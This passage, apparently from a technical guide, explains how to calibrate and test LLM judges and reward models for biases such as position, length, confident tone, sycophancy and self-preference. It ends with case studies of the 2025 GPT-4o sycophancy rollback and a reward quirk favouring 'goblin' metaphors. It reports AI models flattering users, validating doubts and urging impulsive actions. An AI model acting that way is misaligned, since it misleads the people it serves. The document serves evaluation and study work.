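The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs: (60 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.08.

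This number depends on how the pairs are binned. If the company puts all 200 pairs in one bin, the average prediction is 0.715, the rate of agreement is 0.665, and the ECE falls to 0.05, because the prediction that was too low cancels some of the error in the others. Very small bins inflate the ECE. In a bin of ten pairs with a true rate of 70%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 0.12 on average through chance alone, so 200 pairs in 20 bins would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of around 0.1. With 500 pairs in each bin, the ECE would be under 0.02. Two ECE values are comparable only if they come from the same bins and similar numbers of labels.

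Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first. If a team records the predicted probability that this answer is preferred, the observed rate will be 100% in every bin, whatever the model predicted. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, with the label flipped. The table instead records the prediction for whichever answer the model scores higher, which gives the same result here.

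The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the rater agreed and 0 if not. In the example it is 0.228. Unlike ECE, it penalises a model that predicts 50% for every pair. Such a model is useless, but its ECE is zero when each pair counts in both orders. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the company's model. But the Brier score also depends on how predictable the raters are. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.0085 of the 0.228, and the rest comes from raters' choices varying among pairs with the same prediction. If one week's pairs were more evenly matched, the score would rise with no change in the model, so it makes sense to track both measures.

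### Fitting a calibration curve

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct predictions about pairs. It divides every difference in reward by one number, T, before applying the sigmoid. The team chooses the T that minimizes the loss on held-out human choices, using the same loss function that trained the reward model. In the example, the best T is about 1.8. A prediction of 0.90 corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20. Dividing by 1.8 gives 1.22, which the sigmoid turns into 0.77, close to the observed 75%. The predictions of 0.70 and 0.55 become 0.62 and 0.53, and the ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

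The lowest prediction got worse, though, moving from 0.55 to 0.53 when raters had agreed in 60% of those pairs. With T above 1, every prediction moves towards 50%, so the method can't make some predictions more confident and others less.

A few hundred labels are enough for a rough correction because only one number has to be estimated. With the 200 pairs in the example, the 95% interval for the corrected version of 0.90 runs from about 0.67 to 0.85. With 800 pairs, it would run from about 0.72 to 0.82.

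Platt scaling estimates two numbers, a slope and an offset. It suits a judge whose scores the team wants to convert into the chance that a human would pass the answer:

P(human passes the answer) = sigmoid(a × score + b)

If the fit gives a = 5 and b = −3, a judge score of 0.6 means a 50% chance of a human pass, and a score of 0.8 means 73%. The labels should cover a wide range of scores and include plenty of failures, because the slope is hard to estimate from a sample in which nearly all the answers are good. When each pair is counted in both orders, b is zero and the method reduces to temperature scaling.

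Isotonic regression doesn't assume an S-shaped curve. It only requires that a higher judge score never maps to a lower human score. The procedure is to sort the labelled answers by judge score, look for places where the human average goes down as the judge's score goes up, and replace the neighbouring values with their joint average until no decreases remain. Suppose there are equal numbers of answers at five judge scores:

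| Judge's score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

A stepped calibration curve leaves the overall average the same, but its flexibility requires more data because each step depends on its own labels. Estimating a pass rate to within 0.10 takes up to 96 labels, so a curve with ten steps needs roughly 1,000. With fewer, many of the jumps between steps will be noise. Teams should test whichever method they pick on labels they didn't use to fit it.

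None of the three can make the evaluator better at telling good answers from bad. They are increasing transformations of the score (isotonic regression can also create ties), so they never reverse the order of two answers. If the judge scores a long wrong answer above a short right one, calibration won't reverse that order. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers also gives the same result as before, apart from ties.

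However, calibration can change which of two models has the higher average score. Suppose model A's two answers score 0.9 and 0.3, and model B's both score 0.55. A's average is 0.60 and B's is 0.55. If the calibration curve maps 0.3 to 0.2, 0.55 to 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.7, A's average becomes 0.45 and B's becomes 0.50.

### Calibration of current reward models

Reward models are moderately well calibrated on fixed benchmarks. *RewardUQ* trained models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 preference pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. For the two sizes it examined closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the ECE was below 0.1 under every method of estimating uncertainty. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and its confident predictions were slightly overconfident.

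These figures are probably better than a team should expect from an off-the-shelf reward model, because *RewardUQ* discarded any settings with an ECE above 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data before choosing the best ones. An error of 0.1 still matters, because it means predictions are off by ten percentage points on average.

Thies and colleagues tested existing reward models from RewardBench 2, where a model scores four answers and should give the highest score to the right one. They converted the four rewards into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each reward by the sum of the four exponentials. With rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first answer gets 61%. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies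 and colleagues suggest that answers in the first two categories can be partly right, so confidence can rise gradually with quality, whereas a small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong.

Accuracy and calibration can also diverge because only calibration depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves a model's choices, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but it raises a predicted probability of 73% to 88%. A team therefore can't use an accuracy leaderboard to determine whether to take a model's probabilities literally. The software company also can't use either benchmark to determine how well calibrated a model is on questions about its own product, as judged by its own raters.

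### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Many judges output only pass or fail. Two numbers describe their errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge passes

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

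true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 and passes 70% of answers, the true rate is 0.50 / 0.70 = 71.4%. The observed rate is close to the true rate here only because the two kinds of error almost cancel. If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would pass 55%. The observed rate also understates progress, rising only seven points for each ten-point rise in the true rate.

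Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n judged answers, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the human-labelled sample. Suppose the software company has 2,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, of which 143 are good and 57 bad. The corrected 71.4% then has a margin of 7.2 percentage points either way. Judging more answers would shrink only the first term, which is already the smallest.

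If the 200 labels are a random sample, they alone would give a margin of 6.3 points, so the company would do better to ignore the judge in this case. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity. The correction is most attractive when a team measures the error rates once and reuses them for months without new labels.

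Reusing the correction also introduces errors when the judge changes. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.65 while the answers stay equally good. The observed rate rises from 70% to 74.3%. The company, still using the old specificity, computes (0.743 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 and reports 77.6%. The correction has enlarged the drift from 4.3 points to 6.1.

The enlargement comes from dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. An unnoticed shift in the raw pass rate grows by a factor of about 1.4 when J is 0.7 and by a factor of 10 when J is 0.1.

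The same thing happens when a team measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Suppose 60% of model A's answers and 65% of model B's are good. The judge has a specificity of 0.80 for both, but a sensitivity of 0.90 for A and only 0.70 for B, perhaps because B writes in an unfamiliar style. It passes 62% of A's answers and 52.5% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 60% and 46.4%. B, the better model, now appears almost 14 points worse than A, compared with 9.5 points worse in the raw scores.

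Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark with known correct answers. In mathematics, the stronger judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, close enough that sharing the error rates does little harm. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen, and the other judge's was 0.09 and 0.38. In one comparison, the shared correction gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

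Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models can't share error rates, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small labelled sample gives a wide interval. The check also requires labels for every model, which reduces the amount of labelling that sharing avoids.

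### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach is to estimate the judge's average error directly and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average judge score on all answers − average gap on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and the average is 0.78. People label a random 200 of them, and the judge's scores for those 200 are 0.06 higher on average than the human labels. The estimated average human score for all 10,000 answers is therefore 0.78 − 0.06 = 0.72.

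If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judge's scores one of 0.20, the standard error is

√(0.25²/200 + 0.20²/10,000) = √(0.0003125 + 0.000004) ≈ 0.018

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.685 to 0.755. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge score another 90,000 answers would be pointless.

This method improves on the human labels alone only when the gaps vary less than the human scores do. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, averaging the 200 labels without the judge gives a standard error of 0.30/√200 = 0.021. Reaching 0.018 that way would take about 284 labels, so the judge replaces about 84. But if the standard deviation is only 0.20, the labels alone give a standard error of 0.014, and using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

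A refinement called PPI++ removes most of this risk. Fiedler writes it as

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The team picks the λ that minimises the variance. In the unfavourable case above, the best λ is about 0.21, and the standard error is slightly lower than with human labels alone.

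For the pass/fail judge with 2,000 judged answers and 200 labels, plain prediction-powered inference gives a margin of 5.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the labels alone and 7.2 for the sensitivity and specificity correction. Because it does not divide by J, a poor judge makes it less useful but not unstable. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals stayed close to their nominal 95% coverage even where the shared correction failed.

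The method needs labels from the same answers that the team wants to report on. If the team oversamples some groups, it has to weight the gaps the same way it weights pass rates.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's raw score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) passes the score through a calibration curve, then checks separately for each model whether the curve still applies.

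Five configurations answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The baseline was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers. The reference scores came from GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, so the experiment tests how well a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one and doesn't measure agreement with people.

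The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain reference scores for a random part of the baseline's answers, from 5% upwards.
2. Fit a curve from judge score to reference score. The recommended version first combines the judge's score and the length of the answer into one index, then applies isotonic regression to that index.
3. Apply the curve to all the answers, average the results, and add the average remaining error on answers with reference scores, computed with a curve fitted without them.
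4. Repeat the whole calculation, including the fit, on 2,000 random resamples of the prompts to get a confidence interval.

Excluding the deliberately bad configuration, the 95% intervals around raw judge averages contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while those from the full procedure contained it about 95% of the time. Calibration cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023. Intervals that skipped the refitting in step 4, and so treated the curve as exactly known, contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time.

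Rankings improved much less. Raw scores put 90.9% of the pairs of configurations in the right order. Calibrating on the judge's score alone raised this only to 91.8%, as expected, since it barely changes the order of individual answers. Adding length, which lets calibration move a long, overrated answer below a short one, raised it to 94.4%. The paper's headline result, 99% of pairs in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of full reference scoring, is for the largest sample with 5% of the baseline's answers labelled.

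Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking whether the curve applies to a new model or period by collecting 50 to 200 fresh labels and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. Three of the four new configurations passed. The deliberately bad one failed because its reference scores averaged 0.31 below the curve's predictions. When a configuration fails, they advise fitting a new curve or withholding the absolute score. They still report the ranking if the error is too small to change it, as it was here.

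Landesberg and Narayan apply the same rule when scores fall outside the labelled range. Suppose the labelled answers scored between 0.30 and 0.85, and a new checkpoint gets many scores of 0.95. An isotonic curve has no data above 0.85, so it gives 0.95 the same value as 0.85. If more than 5% of scores fall outside the range, they treat this as a warning sign and report only rankings and bounds until someone has labelled answers in the missing region. Even the ranking may be unreliable, since nobody knows whether people like the answers at 0.95 more or less than those at 0.85.

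Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.08. With 200 labels, it has the same chance of detecting an average error of 0.04. A release decision that depends on a difference of 0.03 needs more labels. The test also checks only the average error, so a curve that scores long answers too high and short ones too low can pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within each tenth of the score range, which requires still more labels.

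### When the answers change

A calibration curve can become wrong when the share of good answers changes, even if the judge treats good and bad answers exactly as before. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 71.4% of all answers are good, then 92% of the answers it passes are good. If the product gets worse and only 50% of all answers are good, that figure falls to 82%. A curve fitted to the earlier answers would still convert "pass" into 0.92, which overestimates the probability that a passed answer is good.

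The sensitivity and specificity correction avoids this problem because it uses separate error rates for good and bad answers. Landesberg and Narayan tested the difference on 9,999 preference pairs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the labelled sample had the same mix of outcomes as the test set, their method had an error of 0.009, against 0.032 for the older correction. In the test set, the first answer won about 51% of the time. When they changed the labelled sample so that the first answer won only 30% of the time, their estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The older correction stayed within 0.007 on average.

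The better method for using old human labels depends on what has changed since they were collected. If only the share of good answers has changed, the judge's error rates estimated from those labels still apply, but the calibration curve fitted to them doesn't. If the policy has learned a style that the judge overrates, neither applies. During training, each update can make the policy's answers less like the labelled ones.

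The software company's judge is an example of the second case, since its gap grew from 0.02 to 0.08 while true quality stayed the same. Subtracting the old gap from the week-6 average of 0.78 gives 0.76, which looks like a real improvement. With 200 fresh labels, the company would instead report about 0.70, plus or minus about 0.03.

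## Testing evaluators for specific biases

An evaluator can be right on average but wrong about particular kinds of answers. It is biased if the gap between its score and the human label depends on a feature that should not matter under the standard. The main features to test are the answer's length, its position among the answers shown, its confident tone, its agreement with the user, and whether it comes from the same model or model family as the evaluator.

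Opposite biases can cancel. In this invented example, the software company's judge adds 0.08 to long answers and takes 0.08 off answers that express doubt ("hedged" answers). People rate all four groups equally, and each group makes up a quarter of the total:

| Answers | Human average | Judge's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, confident | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Long, confident | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
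| Short, hedged | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| Long, hedged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Checking the average gap reveals no problem. But if training makes 70% of the answers long and confident, with 10% in each of the other groups, the judge's average score rises to about 0.75 while the average human score stays at 0.70.

### Swapping the order of answers

Position bias is the easiest to test for because the test requires no human labels. The team shows the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counts how often the winner changes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) ran this test on eight LLM judges comparing answers that contained advertising. The judges were inconsistent 31% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge was inconsistent 24% of the time.

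Some of those changes may be noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges from two model families sometimes reversed their verdicts on identical requests, even with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The team therefore also needs to repeat some pairs in the same order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical requests and got a different winner in 1.4% of them, while swapping the order changed 8.8% of winners in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of those changes were due to order. In a multiple-choice setting, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that two of three closed models changed their answers about as often on a plain repeat as on a reordering, so a swap test alone would have made both look biased.

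If a judge picks a given answer with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts on the same pair differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in 55.4% of swapped pairs across four families of open-weight judges, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. Both rates are too high to come from independent noise alone.

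The direction of a model's position bias also matters, and it can differ between studies, so a published figure may not apply to a team's own questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs of summaries, and it chose the second position in 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini chose the second position in 273 of 300 such pairs. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions.

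The usual remedy for order effects is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. Awuni and colleagues point out that this also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Scoring answers one at a time doesn't avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the options in a scoring rubric affects the scores. Even for the least biased judge, balancing that order changed which answer ranked first for 21% to 38% of prompts.

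### Comparing matched answers

The team can create its own tests for length, tone and formatting bias by changing one of these features in an answer, keeping the content the same, and having the evaluator compare the two versions.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five judges. In one set of 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another, the same content appeared as plain prose and with markdown formatting. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so zero means no bias:

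| Judge | Bias towards padding | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A standard length penalty would help with the first three judges and make the last one worse. Soumik also measured position bias by showing the judges two identical answers, and found a bias of at most 0.04. But the judges could call a tie, which is easy when the texts are the same, so they may still have position bias when comparing two different answers of similar quality.

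Training a reward model not to prefer long answers can leave it biased against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers to school mathematics questions with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was padded, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, did worse.

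In a matched comparison, a sensible preference can look like a bias. Longer answers are sometimes more complete, so Soumik included pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Formatting may also help the reader. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The difference between the judges' rates and the human rate is a better estimate of the bias than the judges' rates alone.

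Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human choices on 100 matched pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly liked the lists too, so reward models disagreed with people least on this feature, about 15% of the time. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Across all five features, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

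The rewriting itself is another source of error. A language model told to lengthen an answer may also correct its grammar or make it more polite, and the evaluator may be responding to those changes. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by having the model lengthen the answer and then shorten the result. The evaluator compares these two rewrites, instead of the long one and the original, so that both contain the side effects of rewriting. Single and double rewrites gave significantly different estimates for the same reward models.

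### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Raters may share a bias with the evaluator. If both prefer confident answers, comparing the evaluator's scores with the raters' labels won't reveal the bias. Testing on questions with known correct answers avoids this problem.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A reward model can reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but it should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one. All five models preferred the direct wrong answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training the software company's assistant against such a model would discourage it from admitting uncertainty, even when customers need to know that it is unsure.

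To test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right and added a suggested answer to the user's message, using correct suggestions as a control. The models favoured wrong suggestions 24% to 63% of the time. The older reward model favoured 63% of wrong suggestions but only 60% of right ones, so any change to the prompt seems to have disrupted its ranking. Another favoured 58% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of right ones, which is much clearer evidence of sycophancy.

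The same idea works without known answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a model rate the same text after the user says they like it and again after the user says they dislike it. The average difference between the ratings, called the framing gap, should be zero. For free-form answers, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) generates 64 replies that endorse a user's misconception and 64 that correct it, then compares the two groups' average rewards for each prompt. A team can run this test on replies from its own policy. The share of prompts where endorsement scores higher indicates how often training will favor endorsing the misconception.

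The test prompts should include users who are right, because a test that counted every agreeable reply as sycophantic would overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found that people often favoured validating replies when the user's claim was valid. In two of the sets, the preferred reply was only slightly more likely to show inappropriate agreement, and in the third there was almost no difference. The paper notes that a reward model could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward from such data.

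### Shared origin of judge and answer

Editing an answer can't test a judge for self-preference, because it doesn't change which model wrote the answer. Comparing the judge's scores for its own model's answers with its scores for other models' answers doesn't isolate the bias either, because its own model's answers may be better.

Awuni and colleagues show how much differences in answer quality can distort a measure of family bias. They had judges from four model families compare answers from those families, though no judge saw its own answers. By the obvious measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no bias. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. It is better to compare different judges on the same answers. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi answers received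 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The bias was 7.6 points in both cases and averaged 6.7 points across the four families.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same principle on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models answered 620 doctors' questions, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the bias is

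average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other models rank it fifth on average, its bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Providing a detailed rubric did not remove the bias, and revealing the authors' names reduced it only slightly.

When a judge gives scores instead of ranks, the team must also correct for its general strictness. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, takes the gap between a judge's scores for its own model and for other models, then subtracts the same gap in other judges' scores. If a judge gives its own model 0.85 and others 0.75, while other judges give that model 0.78 and the others 0.72, the self-preference is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. Grok 4.5's self-preference was a negligible +0.11.

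A judge may also pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't answer the question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave 37.6% of its vote to its own inferior answers. After subtracting the share it gave the substitutes, 4.9 percentage points remained. For the 32B version, 11.9 of 22.3 points remained. Across all experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

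This changes the explanation more than the practical problem. If a judge and a policy make the same mistakes, the policy's score is too high whether or not the judge favours its own style. Human labels can help to measure the family effect. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues added blind human verdicts to their analysis. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which subtracted human ratings, found no family effect for any of three answer generators. A team whose judge and assistant share a base model should therefore measure the effect on its own assistant's answers.

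### Regression on several features

In ordinary answers, features come together. Long answers are often also formatted, confident and correct. A regression estimates the effect of each while holding the others and the human-rated quality fixed:

judge's score = a + b × human score + c × (answer is long) + d × (answer is hedged) + error

Here c is how much higher the judge scores a long answer than a short one when people rated the two equally. If human scores are available, the team can subtract them from both sides of the equation and regress the gap between judge and human scores instead, which leaves c and d unchanged.

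*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model of this kind to 5,364 answers from nine language models, with three human ratings per answer on each criterion. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association almost disappeared once human scores were in the regression, because the longer answers in this collection were better. A team that looked only at the correlation between score and length would have made an unnecessary correction for length. Extra terms for a judge's own answers and for answers from its model family showed positive self-bias for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative self-bias for Llama 3 8B.

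Noisy human labels can make an unbiased judge seem to favor long answers. Suppose the judge is perfect and long answers are truly 0.10 better. If half of the variation in human scores among answers of similar length is noise, a regression of the judge's score on human score and length gives the human score a weight of only 0.5. That accounts for 0.05 of the difference, and the remaining 0.05 appears as length bias. Averaging three independent labels per answer reduces this false bias to 0.025. Regressing the gap between judge and human scores on length alone avoids the problem, but it can mislead if the judge compresses its scale. A judge whose scores reflect only half of every real improvement will underrate the better, longer answers and seem biased against length.

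The regression should also compare answers to the same prompt, since training relies on those comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that the overall correlation can be misleading. A length correction reduced the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation grew in magnitude for three of four strong reward models, with longer answers tending to score lower.

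Logistic regression serves the same purpose when judges give pass-or-fail verdicts. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used a regression with terms for each judge, each model that wrote answers, and whether the judge and the model belonged to the same family. Judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to fail their own family's answers.

### Topics, languages and user groups

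A bias can affect only one part of the product. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that self-bias varied by criterion and that most models showed more of it on open-ended questions than on summaries.

The direction of a judge's language bias can depend on whether it scores answers one at a time or compares them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges scoring one answer at a time gave higher scores to answers in languages with less training data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges favoured the English answer when comparing answers in different languages, whether or not it was correct. A company that tests only pairwise comparisons could therefore correct its single-answer scores in the wrong direction.

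Score differences between language groups are hard to interpret because each language usually has its own raters, who may be stricter or more lenient than those for another language, and the answers may also differ in quality. Having bilingual raters score translations of the same answers addresses both problems, provided that someone checks the translations.

Shifts are also hard to detect in small groups. With 200 labels spread evenly over ten topics, each topic has 20. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the company can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.125 or more in a single topic. Oversampling a few groups where an error would do serious harm makes more sense than spreading the labels evenly.

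### Correcting for many tests

If a team runs independent tests on 20 features at the 5% level and the evaluator has none of the biases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold and reporting the biases before it. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported biases. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and reports the biases with the k smallest p-values.

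For five features with p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040 and 0.300, Holm's method identifies two biases and Benjamini-Hochberg identifies four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search, as long as the team confirms the results on new answers, while Holm's method is better for deciding whether to block a release. With thousands of automatically generated pairs, even a tiny bias will be statistically significant, so the team should also decide in advance how large a bias has to be before it acts.

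The team should repeat the tests whenever the judge's model, the prompt or the reward model changes. After a correction, they should rerun all the tests, because removing one bias can increase another. They should also test when there is a new policy checkpoint, because it may produce more of the answers that the evaluator misjudges, or show a new pattern that the existing tests don't cover.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

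OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a bias can go undetected even when a model passes several tests. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

The training combined several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also judged that user feedback probably contributed to the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

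OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Reply to a mistaken user | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total at 80/20 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Neither signal changes between the last two columns, but the total starts to favor agreement once the primary reward's weight falls below about 56%. A team that audited each signal but not the total would miss this shift.

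Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test with a small number of users. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, among other measures, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up could be expected to do well. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users in the test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

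### The goblins

A team can plan a test for a known bias such as sycophancy, but it probably would not have thought to test for mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but it looked for the cause after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

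The first clue came from breaking the mentions down by user setting. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

times as high as in all other responses. The average across ChatGPT hides most of this difference.

The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the mentions of goblins and gremlins. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI took outputs produced during reinforcement learning and compared the rewards for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for other outputs on the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher, which it did in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

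That percentage is a share of datasets and does not measure how much extra reward a goblin earned. Its strength as evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not report. A split of 16 out of 21 would be 76.2%, and a result at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The same percentage across ten times as many datasets would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The comparison also used naturally occurring outputs, so those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the outputs again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of that playfulness.

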